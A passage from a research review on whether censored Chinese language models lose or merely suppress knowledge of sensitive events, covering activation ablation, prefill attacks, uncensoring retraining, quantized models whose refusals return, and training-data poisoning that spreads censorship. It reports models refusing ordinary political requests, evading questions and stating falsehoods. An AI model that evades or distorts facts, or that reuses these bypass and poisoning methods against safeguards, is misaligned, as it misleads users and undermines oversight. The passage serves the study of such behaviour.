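| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Political evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank writes that 72% of the answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date, but those two categories add up to 59%. The total reaches about 72% only if it includes generic filler, which misses the topic but does not necessarily state anything false. Even 59% is high, and only one of the 96 answers was accurate.

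Frank later reran the experiment because the first run had used some questions both to choose the strength of the edit and to measure its effect. The rerun measured the effect on ten separate questions, but the unedited model refused none of them, so the rerun couldn't show that the edit removes refusals. The edited model refused one question each at two of the six layers tested.

### What went wrong in Qwen3-8B

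Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B entangles its facts about an event with the signal that triggers censorship, so ablating the direction removes both, whereas the other three models keep them separate. Even on this account, the facts would still be in the weights. They would be inaccessible only until the edit was switched off.

The edit may instead have deleted the topic of the question. Frank computed the direction from the difference between questions about sensitive Chinese subjects and questions about other subjects, so part of it must represent those Chinese subjects. Without that part, the model may have been left with little more than a question about what happened at some famous place, and Pearl Harbor is a reasonable answer to that. The model could make this mistake without having lost any knowledge of the event it was asked about. Before the ablation, Frank removed whatever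 the direction shared with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety, but this wouldn't have protected history or geography.

In both this explanation and Frank's, the edit deletes the information that a question is about Tiananmen. The explanations differ on whether the direction encodes the facts themselves or only the topic, which the model needs to look up the facts. Frank's control directions, for sentiment, formality and a random vector, don't represent any historical topic. It would help to compute a direction for an uncensored topic, such as the Berlin Wall, in the same way and ablate it at the same strength. If Qwen3-8B also described Pearl Harbor when asked about the Berlin Wall, the confabulation would not depend on censorship.

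Alternatively, the edit may have been too strong. Plain removal requires α = 1, but Frank used values from 2 to 20. At α = 8, which Frank found was enough to eliminate refusals, the component along the direction reverses sign and becomes seven times its original size. At α = 20 it becomes 19 times as large, and Frank reports that coherence suffers. Most refusals survived at α = 2, yet none of the 96 rated answers was a refusal, which suggests that most of them came from the stronger settings. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank no longer calls the edit an exact projection when α differs from 1.

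Ablating the safety direction in the same model produced no answers about the wrong event. This result can still fit the explanation, because the size of an edit depends on h·v as well as α. For a question about Tiananmen, h·v is large for the political direction but probably much smaller for the safety direction, which is almost at right angles to the political one in Qwen3-8B. Ablating the safety direction with the same α would then disturb the model far less.

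Other experiments on Qwen3-8B make it unlikely that the model lacks the facts. When Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted their censorship feature, the model gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen. They had learned that feature from general text, so it may contain less information about Tiananmen than a direction computed from questions about the topic.

In the later study, Frank also tried a different edit on Qwen3-8B, subtracting a fixed multiple of the political direction at a single layer. Without the edit, the model refused all eight questions about Tiananmen. As the edit grew stronger, refusals fell to zero, and three language models acting as judges classified the strongly edited model's answers as factual. The judges' only options were refusal, evasion, official narrative, factual, harmful guidance and incoherent. A fluent answer about the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor, fits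 none of these well, so some wrong answers may have been labeled factual. Frank treats these finer labels as exploratory.

The same judges classified the unedited model's answers on 14 other sensitive subjects. They rated all eight answers factual for each of five subjects: Hong Kong, the Cultural Revolution, the one-child policy, the origins of COVID and the South China Sea. If those ratings are roughly right, Qwen3-8B has broad knowledge of sensitive Chinese subjects, and it would be odd for it to lack knowledge of the best-known one.

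The nearest comparison that uses a long list of checked facts comes from Casademunt and colleagues. Both of their Qwen3 models, one of which also has eight billion parameters, stated more of the facts with the refusal direction removed. That direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones rather than questions about China with questions about other countries, so removing it was less likely to erase the model's representation of the question's subject. The people who made these edited models also trained them briefly afterwards to repair any damage, a step Frank's ablation of Qwen3-8B did not include.

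## Base checkpoints and retrained versions

Editing a finished model's activations can disrupt its recall, as Frank's Pearl Harbor answers show. Comparing the model with its base checkpoint avoids that problem, because the tester changes neither. The two share the same pretraining, so if the base checkpoint states a fact and the finished model doesn't, post-training is the cause. Trying to elicit the fact from the finished model can then help show whether post-training suppressed or removed it. Lin recommends comparing base and fine-tuned versions with external filters held constant, which is simple with downloaded weights.

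A base checkpoint may not respond to a question, so the tester needs a prompt that works for both models, such as the unfinished sentence "Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, was married to the poet". The tester would then count how often each model continues with "Liu Xia".

| Base checkpoint | Successor, after elicitation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| States the fact | States it | Suppression, if a plain question fails |
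| States the fact | Never states it | Post-training removed the fact, or the elicitation was too weak |
| Never states it | Never states it | The model never learned the fact, or no prompt retrieved it |
| Never states it | States it | Post-training taught the fact, or the test of the base checkpoint missed it |

A recent base checkpoint may already have learned some censorship. The web now contains many chatbot answers, and developers may also add model-written questions and answers to the pretraining text. If some of those answers were censored, the base checkpoint could evade a question or repeat the official narrative even before post-training. Its failure to state a fact would then be weaker evidence that the fact is missing.

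### Tests of base checkpoints

Researchers have published very few tests of this kind on Chinese models. The most direct is in Bryan Sanchez's *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, which uses 31 pairs of true and false statements to test Qwen3-8B-Base, the base checkpoint of the Qwen3-8B that Frank edited. The model passed if it gave the true statement a higher probability than any of the false alternatives.

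| Wording of the true statement | Statements | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 8 |
| Pointed | 9 | 2 |
| Accusatory | 8 | 3 |
| Provocative | 5 | 1 |

The examples that Sanchez prints in full have three false alternatives each. If all the statements do, a model that guessed at random would pass each one a quarter of the time, and would pass eight or more of the nine neutral statements about once in 10,000 attempts. So the base checkpoint probably learned something about these subjects in pretraining, including the use of troops against protesters in 1989 and the detention of large numbers of Uyghurs. Some passes were narrow, though. On Tibet, the true statement was only 1.3 times as probable as the most probable false one.

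On the other 22 statements the model passed six times, or 27%, which is about what guessing would give. Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it as the wording gets harsher. A base checkpoint has had no post-training, so any such suppression would have to come from the pretraining text. The wording itself may be a simpler explanation, because the score adds up the log-probabilities of the words in a statement, and a long or unusual sentence scores low even if the model has learned that it is true. The statements also differ in content. The neutral one about Tiananmen concerns military force, while the provocative one concerns censorship. Running the same statements through a base checkpoint from Meta would show how much of the drop is specific to the Chinese model.

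Sanchez gives these scores only for base checkpoints, not for the post-trained versions needed for comparison. The post-trained Qwen3-8B refused all eight of Frank's questions about Tiananmen, so the refusals probably come from post-training. But a model can rank ready-made statements correctly with much less knowledge than it would need to answer a question in its own words.

Sanchez also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached after the model's last layer, on 15 of the true statements and tested it on the other 16. This could reveal stored knowledge, as Deeb and Roger's retraining did. Depending on the model's size and the type of adapter, between 11% and 39% of the held-out statements passed, against a reported 6.5% without the adapter. The 6.5% baseline is inconsistent with the first result. If Qwen3-8B-Base passes 14 of 31 statements unaided, random halves of the list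 should average about 45%. Measured against 45%, the adapter lowered the pass rate on the held-out statements, so the experiment isn't evidence that it uncovered stored knowledge.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compared a base checkpoint with its finished model without asking for any facts. They ran roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the finished model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recorded its activations, and trained the base checkpoint until its activations on those prompts matched. This copy should reproduce the general effects of post-training but miss anything that only unusual prompts bring out. To find these missing effects, they gave the copy and the finished model 518 groups of ten new prompts and measured how far their activations still differed.

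Of the 518 groups, the one on politically sensitive Chinese topics differed most. It was 4.4 standard deviations above the average by one measure of distance and 3.6 by another. The groups also included requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks, which models commonly refuse, so a general tendency to refuse is unlikely to explain the result. When Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 2, the Chinese group was slightly below the average.

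This is good evidence that Qwen's post-training changed how it processes sensitive Chinese questions in particular. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that the comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended the change, because any other effect of post-training could look the same, though in one appendix passage they express "high confidence" that the behaviour was deliberate. The comparison also can't show whether the finished model lost the answers or learned to refuse the questions, since activations would diverge in either case.

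Their result for DeepSeek supports even less. The appendix names a base checkpoint, DeepSeek LLM 7B, but not the model it was compared with. This matters because a peculiarity of the base checkpoint itself would point to pretraining, whereas a difference between it and the finished model would point to post-training. The appendix is similarly unclear about Qwen, which it introduces as a base model even though the detailed results show that the suspected model was the finished one. The DeepSeek signal was also weak, at 1.8 standard deviations by one measure and 0.9 by the other, and Haselhorst and colleagues report no control for it.

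DeepSeek and 01.AI have published larger base checkpoints, for DeepSeek-V3 and Yi. Testing the V3 base checkpoint would be especially useful because R1 was built from it. The test could focus on the facts that R1 fails to state under any elicitation, since those are the only ones that post-training might have removed.

### Retraining R1 on the right answers

Companies outside China have trained the censorship out of finished models. The best known is R1 1776, a version of R1 that Perplexity, an American AI search company, released in 2025. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's description of the method, in which human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise questions on these topics in several languages, and used it to pick out questions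 from users who had given permission. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, this produced 40,000 prompts, and the company collected factual responses for the training.

Perplexity's retraining data for R1 1776 averaged more than 130 prompts per topic. If the model now names Liu Xiaobo's wife correctly, it may have learned her name from DeepSeek's pretraining or from Perplexity's answers, and the reply alone doesn't show which. Perplexity could have distinguished the two cases by leaving some facts out of the retraining data, as relearning tests do, but its aim was to make a useful product.

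Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the company's own test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. A model can do well on that measure while getting names and dates wrong, so the test doesn't show whether censored models lose sensitive knowledge or only suppress it.

Naseh and colleagues provide better evidence because they also questioned the original R1. They started its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated the phrase if R1 still skipped its reasoning, and got past the censorship on 97.86% of their 10,030 questions. For 600 of the questions, they then had two OpenAI models judge whether R1 or R1 1776 answered more accurately. GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1 in 58% of cases, and o3 did in 62.5%.

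The question in the printed example is how the work of the dissident Qin Yongmin related to wider political developments. R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and mentioned that he had founded the China Democracy Party and signed Charter 08. Neither the question nor the phrase that started R1's reasoning contains these facts, so R1 had stored them before anyone retrained it.

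The judges only chose the better of two answers, so their verdicts don't show how accurate either model was. But they do show that retraining R1 on factual answers did not improve its knowledge and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that R1 1776 learned to give full and critical answers even where it had little knowledge.

### Refusals that came back

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that Perplexity's retraining had left some of the censorship in place. Their method extends the technique of starting a model's reasoning with a few words. They make the model continue a sentence such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", then have it write and answer six requests about each topic it lists. If it refuses at least half of them, they count the topic as refused and use it to start another list. They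 first tried this on Tülu 3, whose safety training data is public, and recovered about five-sixths of the 36 topics that its makers had trained it to refuse.

They then applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The model refused none of the sensitive Chinese topics with 16-bit weights, but with 8-bit weights it refused ten clusters of topics, including human rights and sensitive historical events. When they asked the 16-bit version to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it reasoned about the question and described the protests. The 8-bit version left its reasoning empty and gave the same stock apology that R1 gives.

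Developers convert weights to eight bits to save memory, which rounds each weight to a coarser value. Rounding can't add a list of Chinese political taboos to a model, let alone the exact apology that DeepSeek's models use. The refusals must have survived the retraining, which made them unlikely but left them in the weights, much as the facts remained in Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments. The 8-bit model's failure to describe the events of 1989 was also poor evidence of ignorance, since the model it was rounded from could describe them.

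A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own API had been serving the 8-bit version, and Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used the API and got no censored answers to any of their 10,030 questions, probably because they ran their test after the fix. Rager and colleagues point out that their method can't show whether a developer trained a model to refuse a topic or the model generalised from other refusals.

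### Uncensored models that still recite

Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) describes an edited version of the model that García-Ferrero and colleagues steered. The edit reportedly used no new parameters or training data. If so, any specific and correct fact that the edited model states must come from Alibaba's training, whereas R1 1776 could have learned such facts when it was retrained.

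Published tests of such models mostly measure whether they answer. In July 2026, Multiverse Computing (2026) released edited versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B and reported that, on its own benchmark, both moved towards the response rates of models that are uncensored by default, such as Llama 3. Neither a response rate nor Interpretic AI's count of censored answers from Qwen3.8-27B measures accuracy, so a modified model could score well by confidently making things up.

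Hirundo, another company that publishes modified models, distributes its changes to Qwen3.5-4B as an adapter, which FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5-4B-restrictions-removed-lora* lists for hosting. The adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and can be switched off, so a tester can easily compare the model's answers with and without it. But even a small adapter can store new facts. Sanchez's adapter had fewer than 800,000 parameters and memorised all 15 of its training statements in under 50 steps. A tester would need to know what Hirundo trained its adapter on before attributing the modified model's answers to knowledge already in Qwen.

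Removing refusals can also leave the official narrative largely intact, as Casademunt and colleagues found with their smaller Qwen model. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) tested a Qwen model before and after someone removed its refusal direction. The modified version refused nothing. Before the change, 166 of 243 answers about Taiwan contained the phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close variant, nearly always in the first 80 characters. Afterwards, 115 answers still did, 85 of them near the start. Some answers may have attributed the phrase to Beijing, which a count of the phrase wouldn't detect.

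It is cleaner to avoid a developer's post-training than to remove it. An outside group can avoid it by training the base checkpoint to answer questions, using examples that don't mention China. Any sensitive facts the resulting model states would then have to come from pretraining. The Dolphin models, which outsiders made from Alibaba's Qwen 2, may be an early case. Willison (2024), a software developer, passed on a tester's finding that some of them showed little or no Chinese censorship. But the test was informal, and it is evidence about pretraining only if the models started from the base checkpoint and their training examples left out the sensitive facts.

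### What distillation passes on

DeepSeek made its distilled models by retraining other companies' models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. Naseh and colleagues found that these models still censored only a few questions, mostly about Tiananmen, and think it plausible that a few censored answers had slipped into the samples.

To test how easily censorship can spread through training data, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. They then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

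| Censored examples added | New Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| 10, with R1's official narrative | 82% |
| 30, with R1's official narrative | 95.5% |
| 10, with one standard refusal | 98.5% |

The model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. But the censorship spread to other Chinese topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on unrelated questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

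Ten examples of an identical refusal are enough to stop a model from discussing a subject, but they seem unlikely to erase what it learned about Taiwan in pretraining. Naseh and colleagues didn't check whether that knowledge survived. They also started from a Chinese model that may already have learned the official position, in which case the examples only had to elicit it. Repeating the experiment with Llama and then trying to elicit facts about Taiwan would address both problems.

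DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distillation is close to that experiment, because DeepSeek made it from Llama 3.3. Rager and colleagues found that the original Llama refused none of the sensitive Chinese topics, while the distilled version refused many of them, so the training on R1's output must have introduced the refusals. Naseh and colleagues, however, found that the same model censored only 0.15% of their questions. The results may again differ because the two groups started the model's reasoning differently.

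In Rager and colleagues' sample of the distilled model's answers, 96% of refusals came with empty reasoning. But when they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. Skipping the reasoning is therefore only a minor cause of the refusals.

The distilled Llama seems to have picked up R1's refusals more readily than its falsehoods, which Casademunt and colleagues found to be much rarer in the distilled model than in R1. DeepSeek's training samples dealt largely with mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, so they contained little that would replace what Llama had already learned about 1989 and Xinjiang with the official account.

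## Facts that may be missing from the training data

Nearly every fact that researchers have extracted from a censored Chinese model is well known outside China. Liu Xia's name, the demolished mosques of Xinjiang and the declaration of martial law in 1989 all appear in many English texts. Much of what Chinese censors delete was never covered so widely. When a model fails on those less-covered subjects, the simplest explanation may be that it never learned the facts.

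### How the Chinese web loses facts

Censors delete posts and articles after publication, and people who expect deletion often don't write anything. Both contribute to the gaps that Pan and Xu see in Chinese training text about protests.

The text that survives often follows official sources. One example is Baidu Baike, the largest Chinese alternative to Wikipedia, which Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) describe in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. Its editors must register under their real names, every edit is reviewed before it appears, and many pages on national leaders and political events must cite state media. If no state outlet has printed a death toll, an editor of such a page has no acceptable source for it.

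Chinese Wikipedia is free of these rules, but China blocks it. Developers commonly train language software on both Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024). In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike linked politically censored concepts to very different adjectives than embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia did. This is evidence that the two encyclopedias differ in slant, but it doesn't show which facts were missing.

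### What developers are known to remove

Developers can then filter this text further. O'Brien and colleagues showed, by training models on filtered text, that a determined developer can keep a subject out. It is much less clear whether any Chinese company has done this with political topics.

The most official evidence is a June 2025 report by the Cyberspace Administration on the first results of a campaign against the misuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote its statement that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. They read the report as evidence that companies had to restrict political content. That may be right, but the statement doesn't define "questionable". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results*, the campaign targeted problems such as face-swapping, voice cloning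 and unlabelled AI content, so the rejected sources could have been pornographic or full of personal data. The change also can't explain BaiChuan's refusals in Pan and Xu's tests, because they tested a version from 2023.

A July 2024 Financial Times article, summarised in Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, is more direct evidence that companies remove problematic text before training. But an employee of a leading Beijing start-up told the newspaper that the company's underlying model answered very freely, so its output had to be filtered. If the company had also filtered its training data, it had evidently left a lot of problematic text in.

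Companies can also add official text. Ball and Hackemann mention a "mainstream values corpus" that the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, developed for training Chinese models. Adding such text makes the official account more common without removing others.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu don't publish their full training text, the keywords they filter on, or the number of documents they drop. It is also unknown whether their political filters cover English as thoroughly as Chinese. Qiu and colleagues, who audited DeepSeek in detail, did not determine whether its constraints came from the training text, post-training or a service filter.

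### State media in the training text

The open datasets that many developers start from are easier to study. In their Nature study, *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched one of these datasets, CulturaX, for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. CulturaX contains about 189 million Chinese documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers compared these with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They counted a match when a document and an article shared many five-word sequences.

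More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, were matches. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer couldn't avoid state media by blocking a list of addresses.

These figures measure only what the state added to the web, not what it removed. They are also probably too low, because the two collections cover only some of the ways the government shapes the news.

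Waight and colleagues then looked for signs that commercial models had learned from such text. They picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other web pages, gave models the first ten words of each and checked whether they could supply the rest almost exactly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as they completed from a comparison set of common web phrases. The researchers chose phrases that models were especially likely to memorise, so these percentages don't measure how much of Chinese state media the models had memorised overall. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the test on newer models and found much higher rates.

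### How official text tilts a model

Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model using Llama 2 13B, an American model trained on very little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate copies, each on one of three collections: articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then used the same English examples to train every copy to answer questions. Finally, they used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 Chinese prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 given the English examples but no extra pretraining.

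After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time. The other two collections also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

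This model had only learned to predict text in which the official account was common, and nobody had trained it to censor anything. A Chinese model that repeats the official account might therefore have learned it from the web, without any political instruction in post-training.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, whereas a developer would normally mix them in with the rest of the training data. The 80% also measures how often an answer was friendlier to the government, which could mean only a slight change of tone. And the researchers didn't test whether the model could still state facts it had learned in English, so the experiment provides no evidence that official text erases knowledge.

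A model's answers may not show whether it lacks an independent account of an event or just favors the official one. Suppose that 9,500 Chinese pages give the official account and 500 give an independent one. A model trained on all of them will probably repeat the official account most of the time, but it may still store the independent one. If censors then delete the 500 pages, a new model trained on the rest will give much the same answers to a plain question, but a tester won't be able to elicit the independent account from it.

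### The same tilt in Western models

Western developers don't have to uphold Chinese socialist values, but their models are also trained on text from the Chinese web. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media websites and found text from 325 of them.

Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that evaluators couldn't tell which language each had been written in. For GPT-3.5, human evaluators judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53%, close to chance, on questions about other subjects. When a language model was the judge, the rate rose from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for the larger Claude Opus, and from 73% for GPT-3.5 to 84% for GPT-4o. Larger models generally store more facts, so a lack of knowledge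 is unlikely to explain their higher rates.

A translated question can differ slightly from the original, which might affect the answer. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same questions in Chinese, written in both simplified and traditional characters. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use traditional ones. The researchers asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 582 censored keywords, 500 political prisoners and dissidents, 65 other sensitive subjects and, as a control, 491 random nouns.

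One pair of ChatGPT answers is especially useful for telling tilt from loss. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, the model described their festivals and farming and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked the same question, word for word, in traditional characters, it described mass camps, surveillance and forced indoctrination, and called the government's policy genocide. The model had clearly learned about the camps but left them out when the question was in simplified characters. This fits neither loss nor suppression as defined here, since OpenAI presumably hadn't trained the model to hide the camps.

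The overall results varied by model. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell text like Baidu Baike's from text like Chinese Wikipedia's, and it sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles correctly. On sensitive subjects, it labelled significantly more of the simplified answers as censored than of the traditional ones for four of the seven models. One of these, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference on the random nouns, so the good evidence comes from the other three, GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini. For both Claude models, the classifier labelled a substantial share of the traditional answers as censored but almost none of the simplified ones.

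Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show "censorship bias", but they counted any significant difference in refusals between traditional and simplified characters as evidence of it, regardless of which had more. In total, the models refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones. If text censored on the mainland caused the refusals, one would expect more of them in simplified characters.

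Ko found that Western models also did worse in Chinese than in English on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and suspects the training text is the cause. Mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan, and its government controls the main platforms there. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in other languages. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to be friendlier to the government in the local language where the press was less free.

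Western models also sometimes refuse political requests about China. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. In these tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five about Xi, once on the grounds that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Models can evidently learn to treat a subject as dangerous without a Chinese regulator's involvement.

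But text from the web can't account for everything Chinese models do. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts. Messing later ranked nine current models by how favourable they were to China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both English and Chinese. If the Chinese web were the only cause, DeepSeek should have been much closer to its competitors in English, unless it had trained on very different English text.

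### What Kimi K2 knew about Zhuhai

Loss and suppression are hardest to tell apart when a model has learned a fact only weakly. The researchers who ran the Falun Gong interrogation found such a case when they questioned a September 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2, with web search off, about a car attack in the southern city of Zhuhai. On 11 November 2024, Fan Weiqiu, a 62-year-old man, drove into a crowd at a sports centre there, killing 35 people and injuring 43. A court sentenced him to death on 27 December, and the authorities executed him on 20 January 2025.

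When someone asked about "the Zhuhai attack", the model replied that there was no credible report of any large attack there. After the questioner mentioned a car, the model described a driver who had rammed a crowd outside the sports centre. But it gave the wrong date, 11 October, and added that the driver had jumped out and begun slashing people. In a new conversation, it first praised the police and called such incidents "individual cases", then gave the correct date.

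He then named Fan and asked what had happened to him. Kimi K2 replied that there had been no official notice about his case. When he suggested that Fan had been executed in January, it answered that nothing confirmed this, and that the police had identified the suspect only as a 43-year-old man. (The 43 may be the number of people injured, misreported as the suspect's age.) He pressed once more, got no more information, and concluded that the model really lacked it.

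Another language model, working on the same task as an automated investigator, later got the answer. The researchers didn't keep the record of that run, but they repeated it with Claude Sonnet 4 as the investigator. Kimi K2 first refused, then left the attack out of a list of local news, then denied that it had happened. Claude finally tried the prefill "After the November 11, 2024 Zhuhai Sports Center attack, Fan Weiqiu was". Kimi K2 continued the text, saying that he had been arrested at the scene, tried in Zhuhai, sentenced to death and executed on 20 January 2025.

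The death sentence would have been easy to guess, since Chinese courts often impose one for mass killings, but the exact date of the execution would have been hard to guess and wasn't in the prompt. The date was therefore in the weights, and the investigator who had given up was wrong. Without a prefill, the model again denied that any public record of the attack existed.

The researchers saw a mixture of poor recall and censorship in Kimi K2's answers, and said the model seemed to have had little training on events after June 2024. An uncensored model trained on only a few reports of an event might also deny it, get the month wrong or confuse the details with those of another attack. Even after another prefill that supplied most of the story, Kimi K2 gave the execution date as the date of the court's judgment.

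Other parts of its behaviour look more like the result of training. Poor recall doesn't explain why the model declined to discuss the attack in case doing so encouraged violence, or why it praised the police before giving any facts. However, the model could have learned the praise from official reports, which probably made up much of the Chinese coverage.

Asking Kimi K2 about a similar attack outside China could help separate the two causes. In December 2024 a man drove a car into a Christmas market in the German city of Magdeburg. If Kimi K2 also denied that attack and got its details wrong, weak training on recent events would explain much of its response to questions about Zhuhai. If it described Magdeburg accurately, censorship would be the better explanation, although the German attack may have had more coverage.

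The Zhuhai case also involved facts that the Chinese authorities had announced themselves. A training-data filter that allowed official news would have kept reports of the death sentence and the execution. If officials had never published the outcome, Kimi K2 might have given the same denials, and no prefill would have produced the date.

### Liu Xiaobo, the Japanese scientist

In Pan and Xu's study, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. This error looks like a result of missing knowledge, because the Chinese government has no reason to want people to think that he was Japanese. Training in the official line would more likely produce a refusal, or a statement that Liu was a convicted criminal, which is how the government described him.

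The answer is odd even as a guess, though, because Liu Xiaobo is plainly a Chinese name, and a model with no other information about him should at least have described him as Chinese. Training that suppressed the true answer might also have suppressed everything close to it, or the model may not have been very good.

Pan and Xu don't name the model, and the most likely explanation depends on which one it was. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023. One of these is Baidu's Ernie, and *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* describes the Ernie series' training collection as the largest in Chinese. A model trained mainly on Chinese text could easily have missed Liu, because censors have removed his name so thoroughly. If the model was DeepSeek, it is much harder to believe that it hadn't learned about him. R1 could state that another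 dissident had signed Charter 08, and it would be strange to have learned that without learning about Liu, one of the charter's authors.

For an early model, then, a gap in the training text is the better explanation, but a single answer is weak evidence. Pan and Xu's published data include the model's other answers to the same question. If those are all also wrong, each in a different way, the model probably hadn't stored anything about him.

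### How the best-known facts get in anyway

Chinese developers also train their models on text from outside the Chinese web, which is the main objection to the argument that the models lose sensitive knowledge. The Financial Times reported that their models need large amounts of English text, and Alibaba describes the three trillion tokens used to train an early version of Qwen as Chinese, English and multilingual. Removing every critical page about June 1989 from the Chinese text would still leave decades of English news reports, memoirs and history books.

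Wikipedia is another route into the training data. Only 0.04% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX come from Wikipedia's own site, about one for every 41 that match state-coordinated media. But when Waight and colleagues searched for text copied from a similar number of Wikipedia pages, the ratio was one to 12. Other websites evidently republish a good deal of Wikipedia, and blocking Wikipedia's address doesn't remove those copies. Developers can also download the whole encyclopedia as a single file.

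A third route is text written by Western models, which is now common on the web and which some developers may collect deliberately. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026 of distilling Anthropic's models on an industrial scale, according to the law firm digest Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Even if that is true, answers collected to teach a model programming would contain little about Chinese history.

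These routes don't work equally well for every fact.

| Kind of fact | Example | How it could reach a Chinese model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous abroad | The killings of June 1989, the camps in Xinjiang, Charter 08 | English news and books, Wikipedia, answers from Western models | Stored in most large models |
| Recorded abroad, but rarely | One of the thousands of names in a US government commission's database of Chinese political prisoners | A few English pages | Depends on the model's size and on chance |
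| Recent | The execution of the Zhuhai attacker | Official announcements and a few months of news | Stored weakly, if at all |
| Local and mostly in Chinese | The 2013 village protest in Xiamen | Chinese posts that survived deletion, and copies kept abroad | Quite possibly missing |

A fact that a model learns from English text may also be hard to retrieve in Chinese. In the Llama experiment, training on Chinese articles affected answers in Chinese most, and it affected other languages more if they shared characters with Chinese. English shares very few characters with Chinese, so a Chinese model could have learned about an event from English newspapers and still give only the official account when asked in Chinese.

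For local events, the open training data could help show where the facts were lost. Researchers could run the opposite of Waight and colleagues' search by counting how many articles from the archive of deleted Chinese articles that Naseh and colleagues used for their topics are still in CulturaX. If reports of the Xiamen protest are missing even from this dataset, which no Chinese company filtered, censors probably removed them before any developer could collect them. If the reports are there, a model trained on the same crawl could have learned from them, and it would be worth looking for those facts in its base checkpoint.
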